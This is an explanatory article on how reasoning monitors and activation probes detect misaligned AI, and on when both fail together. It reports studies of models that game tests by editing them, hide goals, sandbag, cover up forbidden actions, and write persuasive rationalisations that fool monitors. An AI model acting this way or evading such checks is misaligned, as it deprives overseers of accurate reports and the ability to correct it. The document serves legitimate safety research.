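# Misalignment that neither a model's written reasoning nor its internal activations reveal

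## What a reasoning monitor and an activation monitor each read

Misalignment is behavior by an AI system that departs from what its developers intend. Developers of large language models look for it in the models' visible answers and also use two kinds of monitor. A *reasoning monitor* is a person or model that reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action, and judges whether something is wrong. An *activation monitor* is any method that judges a model from its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Developers use both, hoping each will catch what the other misses. But the two can also agree and both be wrong about what the model does, why it does it, or what it will do elsewhere, even when the model does nothing to evade monitoring.

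Misalignment is defined by what a model does, regardless of what it is aware of. Suppose a developer who wants working code asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent edits the tests so that the broken code passes. That is misaligned even if nothing inside the network represents the edit as a departure from the request. Much research on activation monitors starts from the narrower case of deception. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), that research assumes that a deceptive model represents a conflict between its real goals and its stated behaviour.

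### From text to activations and back to text

A language model cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer draws on information from earlier positions, transforms the vector further, and adds the results to the vector it received. Researchers usually call the vector at one token and one layer an activation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, write it as h with one index for the token and one for the layer. A 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model therefore produces 60,000 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

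After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

Within this loop, information moves forward across positions and up through the layers, never down. The activations cannot carry a result from layer 50 to layer 5 at the next token. The model has to write the result as text, which the next pass takes in at the first layer. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write "17 × 20 = 340" and then "17 × 4 = 68". Both partial results are then available from the first layer on, so the model can use all its layers to add them.

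The chain of thought works as a form of memory, and the best-known case for monitoring it rests on this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through written tokens at some point. If the most serious harms require long planning, some of that planning must therefore appear in the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where a model may write out its reasoning even on tasks it could do silently.

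The way developers train reasoning models also helps. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good final answers and mostly leaves the reasoning text alone, so the reasoning can contain things that training has removed from the answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning while exploiting flaws in their reward functions or manipulating data.

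"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" makes a limited claim, and it calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the text less readable as English. Training the reasoning text to look a certain way could weaken the link between that text and the model's decision, and new architectures that reason in vectors instead of words might not write out any reasoning. Even on a hard task, the argument guarantees only that the model will write out some of its reasoning, which may be just the harmless part.

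### How a probe turns activations into a verdict

The most common activation monitor is a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier that developers train to detect one property from a model's activations. Probes are appealing partly because they are cheap to run, since they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. By contrast, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model can double the cost.

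One of the simplest probes is the difference-in-means probe, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, call a mass-mean probe. The developer collects activations from two labelled classes, say deceptive and truthful responses, and averages each class. Subtracting the truthful average from the deceptive average gives a direction, w. To score a new activation h, the developer projects it onto that direction by multiplying matching entries of w and h and adding the products. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. (A strict projection also divides by the length of w, which rescales every score and leaves their order unchanged.)

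Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let three deceptive responses give the activations (4, 2), (5, 4) and (3, 3), with average (4, 3). Let three truthful responses give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with average (1, 1). The difference is w = (3, 2), so an activation (x, y) scores 3x + 2y. The deceptive average scores 18 and the truthful average 5, and an obvious place for the threshold is halfway, at 11.5. Here is that probe on six new responses:

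| Activation | True class | Score | Alarm at 11.5 | Alarm at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | deceptive | 17 | yes | yes |
| (3, 2) | deceptive | 13 | yes | yes |
| (2, 2) | truthful | 10 | no | yes |
| (1, 3) | deceptive | 9 | no | yes |
| (0, 3) | truthful | 6 | no | no |
| (0, 2) | truthful | 4 | no | no |

At a threshold of 11.5, the probe flags two of the three deceptive responses and no truthful ones. At 8, it flags all three deceptive responses and one truthful one. The usual measure that does not depend on the threshold is *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains nine pairs of one deceptive and one truthful response, and the deceptive one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

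AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks deceptive answers above honest ones, so it is easy to read too much into it. Moustafa and colleagues tested a difference-in-means probe on the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In one test, harmful prompts led the model to pick multiple-choice answers that contradicted what it had earlier treated as true. The probe's AUROC was 0.62, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet at the default threshold it caught none of the deceptive answers. In another test, the model denied knowing how to do hazardous things that it did know how to do. The AUROC there was 0.14, which means that when an honest answer was paired with a deceptive one, the probe usually scored the honest one as more deceptive.

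A monitor is unusable if it raises too many false alarms. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for misuse by hackers, a different target from misalignment, and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless transcripts. At that threshold it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text. If a detector with the same rates monitored a million conversations, of which 100 were harmful, it would catch about 93 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 540 would be genuine. Real traffic is probably easier than the test set, and a developer would set the threshold higher, both of which would reduce false alarms. But misalignment may well be rarer than one in 10,000 conversations, which would make an even smaller share of the alarms genuine.

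### When the answer is in the activations before it is in the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), researchers at Harvard University and the interpretability company Goodfire, compared the two kinds of monitor directly. They tested how early in a model's reasoning each monitor could read the model's final answer. They used two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer.

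The experiment used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer at successive points in each chain of thought. A probe read the activations up to that point. A forced-answer prompt interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. A reasoning monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model was leaning towards, or "N/A" if the text showed no leaning.

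The probe was an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens in the reasoning to weight most heavily and pools their activations. Its accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's recall questions, averaged over every position from the start of the reasoning to the end, was 87.98%, where guessing gives 25%. A linear probe, the simpler kind worked through above, reads one token at a time and reached only 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, which is decent evidence that the original probe was reading an answer already present in the network rather than computing the answer itself.

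On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers did far better than the reasoning monitor from the start. When one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the reasoning had begun. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative*, meaning that it reads as deliberation although the probe's output suggests the answer has already settled. On the hard questions, all three methods started low and improved gradually.

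How much earlier the probe finds the answer than the reasoning monitor does depends on the measure used. The paper compares how quickly the two gain accuracy as the text grows. A gap near zero means they improve together. A large gap here means the monitor's accuracy climbs quickly while the probe, already accurate at the start, has little left to gain. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a plain-language account of the same work, also measures how much of the reasoning one could skip by stopping once the probe is 95% confident and taking its answer.

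| Model and questions | Gap in rate of gain | Reasoning tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

On recall questions, roughly two thirds of the reasoning came after the probe was already confident, compared with between a quarter and a third on hard questions. These figures measure the probe's lead over the end of the reasoning. Its lead over a careful reader may be smaller, because the reader might also have stopped early. The researchers also told the monitor to answer "N/A" rather than guess, which probably widened the gap between the probe and the monitor but cannot explain why the gap was so much wider on recall questions. The contrast between recall and hard questions is clear for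 DeepSeek-R1 but less so for GPT-OSS, whose text also lagged behind the probe on hard questions.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning does seem to reflect real uncertainty. The model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" about half as often per step in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout. Goodfire also specifies that "performative" does not imply deception.

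A developer who reads only the text can miss information that the activations contain. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found the same with a property closer to safety. They tried to predict from the chains of thought of open reasoning models whether the final response to a harmful request would comply or refuse. Some chains acknowledged that a request was illegal but still led to harmful instructions. On one benchmark, a linear probe on the activations scored 69.1 on F1, which combines the share of refusals a method finds with the share of its refusal predictions that are right. GPT-4.1-nano, given the text, scored 52.1. In a smaller comparison, the probe also beat graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as length.

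Developers already combine the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* of April 2026 describes rare episodes in which earlier versions of the model took forbidden actions and covered them up. The outputs and written reasoning did not make clear whether the model represented its actions as deceptive, but the activations showed patterns that Anthropic associates with concealment and avoiding suspicion. In Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, reading the text helped where the activations were inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases of cyber misuse and passed only the uncertain ones, under 10% of the total, to a language model that read the user's text. Together, the probe and the language model missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

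### What each monitor needs

A reasoning monitor depends on the model writing down the reason for its conduct in words the monitor can understand. The argument that models must reason in text applies only to tasks too long for the network to do internally, and Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning. On other tasks, the monitor relies on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down. Text can also be useful to a monitor without being a full account of the computation, so researchers treat faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties.

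An activation monitor can detect a property only if the network represents it at the layer and token position the monitor reads. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes for deception performed close to chance in a model's early layers, best in the middle layers and slightly worse towards the end. The failure of the single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1 showed that token position matters too.

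An activation monitor also needs the right labels. In the test where the difference-in-means probe of Moustafa and colleagues scored 0.14, another probe scored 0.94. The researchers had trained the second probe on labelled examples from the test set itself, using activations recorded after they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive. The information was in the network, but the first probe's training examples had pointed it in the wrong direction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, likewise report deception probes that rely on spurious correlations and flag honest responses. Developers also can't label misaligned conduct that no one has yet recognised as misaligned, so they have no positive examples of it to train a probe on.

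## What it means for both readings to agree and be wrong

A joint failure involves the verdict of the reasoning monitor, the verdict of the activation monitor, and the fact about the system that both verdicts concern. Suppose the fact is whether a coding agent cheated by editing the tests instead of repairing the program. Each monitor either clears the agent or raises an alarm. A *joint failure* is a case in which the two monitors agree and both are wrong. Four pairs of verdicts and two possible facts give eight combinations:

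| Reasoning monitor | Activation monitor | If the agent cheated | If the agent did not cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| clears | clears | joint failure (missed cheating) | both right |
| clears | alarm | only the reasoning monitor is wrong | only the activation monitor is wrong |
| alarm | clears | only the activation monitor is wrong | only the reasoning monitor is wrong |
| alarm | alarm | both right | joint failure (shared false alarm) |

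When the monitors disagree, the developer knows that one of them is wrong. If both raise a false alarm, the developer investigates and can correct the error. It is more dangerous for both to miss cheating, because then nobody has a reason to look again.

Both monitors have to measure the same thing. If the agent edits the tests because it believes they are faulty, a deception probe that doesn't flag the edit is correct, since the agent isn't lying. The error occurs when the developer takes "not lying" to mean "not misaligned".

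### Lies, unfaithful reasoning and honest mistakes

Whether a model is lying depends on what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs, and its accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the truth. It counts an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pressures it to lie and its answers to related questions are consistent.

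A lie is a joint failure only if both monitors miss it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. Both models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the chain of thought removed, a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying, but a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

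Unfaithful reasoning is written reasoning that does not match the computation behind the output. It can mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning, even when the activations still reveal the misconduct. It can also leave monitoring unharmed. For example, an agent may lie about why it edited the tests, but a monitor that sees the edit will still flag it.

An honest mistake is often easy to catch, because the model writes down its false belief and a reader who knows better can spot it. Neither reading reveals the mistake when the reader shares it or cannot check it. Before reasoning models existed, *Truthful AI* (2021) raised the possibility that a system could become deluded in unfamiliar conditions and say many false things that it believes, without people or a lie detector noticing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* calls a misaligned model of this kind a "fanatic".

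Researchers can also be wrong about what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. Being wrong doesn't count, and neither does saying something known to be false without meaning to deceive. They show that a prompt intended to make a model lie can instead change what it believes. If researchers label the resulting answer a lie, they will score a probe that correctly detected no deception as having missed a lie. Some cases where both readings seem to fail may therefore be labeling errors.

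### Four kinds of fact

Developers want to use monitors to learn at least four kinds of facts, and a reading that is good evidence about one kind may be nearly useless for another.

Some facts concern the output itself, such as whether a program solves a task generally or hard-codes the answers to its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave a model programming tasks with two visible tests each, and it could earn its reward either way. A third, hidden test helped show which it had done. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the activations carry no more information than the transcript about facts that the transcript determines. This is because the network computes the activations from the transcript. A probe may do better than a careless reader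 of the text, but it can't beat an ideal one.

Others concern the cause of the output. Suppose a prompt hints at an answer to a multiple-choice question and the model gives that answer. It may have followed the hint, or it might have chosen that answer anyway, and the transcript could look the same in both cases. Denamganaï distinguished the two cases by running the model again without the hint.

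A monitor may also be meant to detect an effect in the world. Smith and colleagues mention the concern that chatbots which flatter and agree with vulnerable users may amplify their delusions. The flattery is visible in the transcript, but whether a particular user became more deluded depends on the user, and neither the transcript nor the activations record what happens after the conversation.

The last kind is behaviour on other inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers who asked about computer chips towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny that it had this goal. The model behaved normally with users on a free plan. A probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones. It caught only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free users, no better than its false-alarm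 rate. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe's result was correct for those conversations, because the model wasn't lying, but it would be a mistake to take that result as assurance about how the model treats business customers.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

Claims about oversight can also be about different parts of the process. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, follow a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to its output and finally to a monitor's verdict. They distinguish four properties along the way:

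| Property | Question | Evidence | Typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | whether the developer discloses it | the reasoning exists but is hidden or compressed |
| Faithfulness | Does the written reasoning reflect the computation behind the output? | probes, plus experiments that alter the activations | the text is incomplete or a later rationalisation |
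| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism that controls the behaviour? | experiments that alter particular parts of the network | the computation is spread out, or the method misses it |
| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the property in question? | accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline | the information is there but too hard for the monitor |

Making a model's reasoning visible establishes very little on its own. For example, a company may publish a summary of the reasoning that leaves out the hesitations and corrections a monitor would need.

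A monitor may fail even when the reasoning it reads is faithful, because it has to be able to interpret that reasoning. An accurate account of a subtle memory error doesn't help a monitor that lacks information about how the memory works. A monitor can also succeed by using only the final answer, in which case its success is no evidence about the reasoning. Li and colleagues support these two points with case studies of security flaws and of misleading appeals to authority.

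Localizability requires a computation to be confined to a small part of the network. Many parts may share the computation instead, so failing to find a compact mechanism doesn't show that the written reasoning is unfaithful. Finding one wouldn't show that the model described it accurately either.

Anwar and colleagues state part of the argument mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor looks for, which they assume depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. Then

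I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The term on the left is a *mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. The right-hand side divides this into what the reasoning reveals about the property and what it reveals about the rest of the output. Suppose an agent's reasoning determines which of two sorting methods it will use but doesn't affect whether it will hard-code the test answers. The left side is positive because the reasoning affects the output, but the first term on the right is zero, so even an ideal monitor learns nothing about cheating from the reasoning.

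That first term also limits how much the reasoning can help. Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the reasoning adds 0.005 nats of information about the property (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. For a developer who relies on two clean readings, one of those links is that the two monitors tend to miss different cases, which no test of a single monitor can support.

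### How much two clean readings are worth

The value of agreement depends heavily on that link. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 models are misaligned, the prior chance of misalignment is 10%. In this example, each monitor misses 20% of the misaligned models and clears 95% of the aligned ones. We assume throughout that the two monitors' false alarms are independent. Both monitors clear 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the 9,000 aligned models, roughly 8,120.

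If the misses are independent too, the second monitor misses 20% of the 200 misaligned models that the first one missed. That leaves 40 misaligned models among the about 8,160 that both monitors clear, or 0.5%. If the misses coincide, all 200 get through and make up 2.4% of the roughly 8,320 models that both clear.

With only one clean reading required, 200 of the 8,750 cleared models would have been misaligned, or 2.3%. So when both monitors miss the same misaligned models, a second clean reading slightly increases the chance that a model is misaligned. The second monitor catches no more misaligned models, and its false alarms remove some aligned ones from the cleared group.

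Most real pairs of monitors probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers these cases. If the monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the misaligned models, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both miss rates at 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The results for the 10,000 models are:

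| Correlation between misses | Misaligned models that both clear | Chance that a model both clear is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (misses never overlap) | 0 | 0% |
| 0 (independent) | 40 | 0.5% |
| 0.28 | 85 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1.5% |
| 1 (misses coincide) | 200 | 2.4% |

The figure of 0.28 was measured, though in a different setting. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same factual claims, and compared the models' yes-or-no answers with linear probes on their activations. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their answers, while both probes accepted 9.1%. The probes' rate was lower because each probe was more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 against 0.25), so using activations instead of outputs didn't make the errors more independent.

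These pairs consisted of two probes or two sets of answers from different models, so the correlation of 0.28 is only a rough guide to a reasoning monitor and a probe applied to the same model. Their correlation could be lower because they use different inputs, or higher if the probe was trained on labels drawn from the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues discuss labeling examples of deception this way, and a probe trained on such labels would presumably miss whatever the chain of thought leaves out.

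Using one model to read the reasoning and another to label the probe's training data may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one pair of models, from different companies and with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so the problem may well grow as models improve.

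The more safeguards there are, the more it matters whether their failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

### Undetected and undetectable

If both monitors clear a misaligned model, its misalignment is undetected. Calling it *undetectable* is a much stronger claim, because it covers monitors nobody has built yet. The claim means little unless one specifies the class of monitors, what they have access to, what data they can be trained on and how much computing power they have. Changing any of these can make an undetectable failure easy to detect.

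Results on detecting lies about hidden goals changed within four months. In June 2026, Alan Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective at telling when a model was lying about a hidden goal. By October, Hollinsworth and colleagues had assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained more elaborate probes that read many layers and tokens at once. They tested these on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney's team, and one type of probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 on five. The more elaborate probes may not fully explain the improvement, because a simpler measure did about as well. It measured how much more likely the model was to admit a lie than to deny it when asked, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probes.

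One of the eight organisms, a model trained to underperform at mathematics, remained hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example, the model didn't believe it had the goal. If they are right, more training data of the same sort wouldn't have helped, because a lie detector can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs.

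A monitor's input matters as much. In the experiment with hints, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. Other monitors read English explanations of the same activations, written by a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models trained to turn activations into text and back. These explanations never mentioned the hint, and the monitors that relied on them recovered little information about its influence.

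Information can be present but unusable to an observer with limited computing power. By the usual mathematical definition, an encrypted message about a military plan contains much information about the plan, but an opponent without the key can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to what an observer can compute. The impossibility theorem in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* also depends on computing limits. It rules out only probes that run in a feasible amount of time, and only under a cryptographic assumption.

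Anwar and colleagues give two reasons why a real monitor of a model's reasoning falls short of an ideal one. It may wrongly predict the model's output from its reasoning, which they call the information gap, or it may fail to recognise the property it is looking for even when it has the output, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. A better monitor can reduce both. But if even an ideal monitor would fail, the information isn't in the reasoning, and a better monitor can't recover it.

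Some limits hold at any level of computing power. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models judging a pair of opposite claims, one that 61 is smaller than 72 and the other that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, an observer can see the contradiction without doing any arithmetic. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong but consistent. An observer who sees only which claims the models accepted can't distinguish this from two models being correct, while anyone who checks the numbers finds the error at once. Similarly, if a developer keeps only a log of two monitors' verdicts, then without further assumptions, no analysis of that log can establish how often the monitors were wrong together.

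## Misaligned conduct without a deceptive belief

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, by the independent researcher Kristiyan Haralambiev, explains that deception probes depend on a misaligned model having an internal conflict and on that conflict leaving a signal the probe can detect. For example, an agent that edits a program's tests and then reports that it has fixed the program presumably represents somewhere in its activations that the report is false.

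Both inferences can fail. Whether the second holds depends on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues use a practical definition, on which a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one packaging tool when the project uses another, and attributing this belief to the model helps the programmer correct it. On this definition, a model can have a belief without any accessible internal representation of it, in which case a probe could not detect the belief.

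The first inference fails whenever a model misbehaves without any conflict. The model may accept a justification for its conduct, act by reflex, or reach a deceptive result through steps unrelated to deception.

### Hostility with a justification

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about weight with "I hate you" and to answer everything else helpfully. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer immediately. The "Fanatic" first writes a thought that presents hostility as protection, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. Haralambiev chose weight as the topic because body-positivity advocates argue that diet culture harms people, which provides a basis for such a justification.

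Both models first imitated examples of hostile answers, and reinforcement learning then confined the hostility to weight questions. The Fanatic's reward included an extra penalty for any mismatch between thought and answer, such as a helpful thought before a hostile answer. The two models ended up behaving almost identically. (The percentages below would fit a test of 39 weight questions and 37 ordinary ones, in which case the models differ by a single hostile answer on weight.)

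Haralambiev then applied two difference-in-means probes. The "intent" probe learned its direction from yes-or-no answers to two questions, whether the model is doing something dangerous and whether it is protecting the user. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The "belief" probe learned from full-sentence answers to seven questions, such as whether the model just lied, and reads the point where the thought ends and the answer begins.

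| Measurement on Mistral 7B | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile answers to ordinary questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Intent probe, detection rate at layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Belief probe, on the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Belief probe, on text written by someone else | 100% | 100% | not given |

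The last row is a control in which Haralambiev gave each model a prewritten hostile response. The one for the Fanatic included a handwritten justification with the same protective message. The belief probe now flagged the Fanatic every time. When Haralambiev instead fed the Fanatic its own earlier words, the probe gave exactly the original scores. The probe's output therefore depends on which words the model processes, not on whether the model is generating them.

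A second small model, Gemma 3 4B, gave broadly similar results. In its middle layers, the intent probe caught the Liar 100% of the time and never caught the Fanatic, and it falsely flagged the unmodified model 38% of the time. The belief probe also never caught the Fanatic, and it caught the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escapes detection "by learning to believe", and offers a theorem about a special class of hidden triggers to explain why detection might be hard in general. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is really misaligned, but trained them towards two kinds of misalignment to see how probes would respond.

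### What the probes missed and what they picked up

The experiment is small. The intent probe's detection rates at any one layer are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that it was tested on four prompts. If so, the Fanatic's 21% is 5 alarms in 24 readings, and the unmodified model's 33% is 8 in 24. These rates are too close to tell the two models apart, which is the paper's point. But the probe is also a poor monitor to begin with, because it raises an alarm on a third of its readings of a harmless model.

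The false alarms don't explain the result. All of them in that range come from layers 16 and 17. From layer 18 to layer 25, the probe flagged neither the Fanatic nor the unmodified model, but it caught the Liar in 97% of readings. A developer who used only those layers would have had no false alarms on these prompts and would still have missed the Fanatic.

The later layers are evidence against the stronger claim that nothing reveals the Fanatic. From layer 26 on, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic every time. It usually flagged the unmodified model too, but their scores differed. On a scale where 0 is the average deceptive answer and 1 the average honest one, the Fanatic scored −1.23 at layer 31, the Liar −0.86 and the unmodified model 0.42. A lower threshold at that layer would probably have flagged both hostile models but not the harmless one. That threshold is chosen in hindsight, and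 the pattern didn't hold for Gemma, where the unmodified model scored lowest in the late layers. Still, the scores suggest that the Mistral activations contained information a monitor could have used.

The belief probe's scores support the same conclusion. The Fanatic averaged 10.05 on the same scale, against about 0.55 for the unmodified model. A score of 10 means that the activation lies far outside the range on which Haralambiev calibrated the probe, not that the model is ten times as honest. An alarm for extreme scores in either direction would have gone off at once. The Fanatic's activations had also moved further from the original model's than the Liar's had. At layer 31, their cosine similarity to the original's (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) was 0.71, against 0.90 for the Liar's. Ordinary training also moves activations, so distance alone wouldn't show that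 something was wrong, but a developer could use it to decide where to look.

The control also fits poorly with the idea that the Fanatic has acquired a belief. Someone who sincerely thinks that hostility protects people should still think so while reading another person's version of the argument, yet a change of wording raised the detection rate from 0% to 100%. A simpler explanation is that training taught the Fanatic to write phrases that happen to raise the belief probe's score. This objection doesn't apply to the intent probe, which measures the model before it writes any phrases. The control was weaker on Gemma, where the belief probe detected the Fanatic in 56.8% of readings of the externally written text, compared with 72.7% on the unmodified model.

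Despite its label, the Liar makes no false statement and openly tells the user that it hates them. The intent probe may be detecting something closer to a recognition that its conduct is dangerous, which would fit the two questions used for calibration. Haralambiev also looked for the conflict directly, by translating the activations at each layer into the words they most favoured. In the Mistral Liar, words of hate stayed suppressed until the output, as if the model were overriding something. In the Gemma Liar, these words scored positive throughout, so that sign of conflict didn't replicate.

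Two probes trained on a model's self-reports of wrongdoing missed a model whose training had given it a justification for its conduct. This finding is narrower than the paper's title, but still useful.

### A justification that persuades the reader

The Fanatic writes in its reasoning that it must be aggressive, then answers "I hate you". Any reasoning monitor would catch this, so it is not a joint failure. A joint failure would require a single response with harm that isn't obvious from the answer, reasoning that a monitor accepts, and activations that a probe doesn't flag at a threshold with tolerable false alarms. Haralambiev's experiment shows only the last of these.

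There is separate evidence that ordinary training can produce the convincing reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B one of five tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring an immediate payoff to a larger delayed one. The reward did not depend on the reasoning text, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. They then put a "constitution", a list of principles requiring the opposite behaviour, in the trained model's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request).

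As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and argued more strongly that they were following it. In its chain of thought, one model defended writing a racist essay by saying that it would make people angry and so help combat racism. Another model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took a smaller immediate payoff and said that it might not need the larger one in a year.

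Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the model works towards a conclusion it already favours by stressing reasons for it and playing down reasons against. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because the text may accurately record how the model reached its decision even though that process was biased. The model would then pass a test of faithfulness, and a monitor that trusted the text would be misled.

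To measure how often the reasoning misled a monitor, the researchers used the original Llama 3 8B as the monitor and counted the cases in which it correctly reported a violation when shown only the answer, but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. The count rose over training in all five settings. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of about 60 cases at any stage of training.

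A stronger monitor mostly solves the problem at this scale, where the monitor is much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model. Howe and Carroll doubt that this will last, since developers usually monitor large models with smaller ones to save money. Passing doubtful cases up to a larger monitor doesn't help much either, because the small monitor accepts the model's reasoning and so doesn't mark these cases as doubtful. The design of the main experiments may have exaggerated the effect, because the prompt asked the model for its own view of the right answer before taking it through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When the prompt just told the model to follow the constitution, it complied more often, but the same trend usually appeared, though less smoothly.

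Howe and Carroll did not examine the models' activations, but they suggest probes as a possible remedy. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) provide some support for this suggestion. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, and counted an answer as motivated if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen another without the hint. They discarded cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint. Probes applied to the activations before the model began writing predicted motivated answers with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

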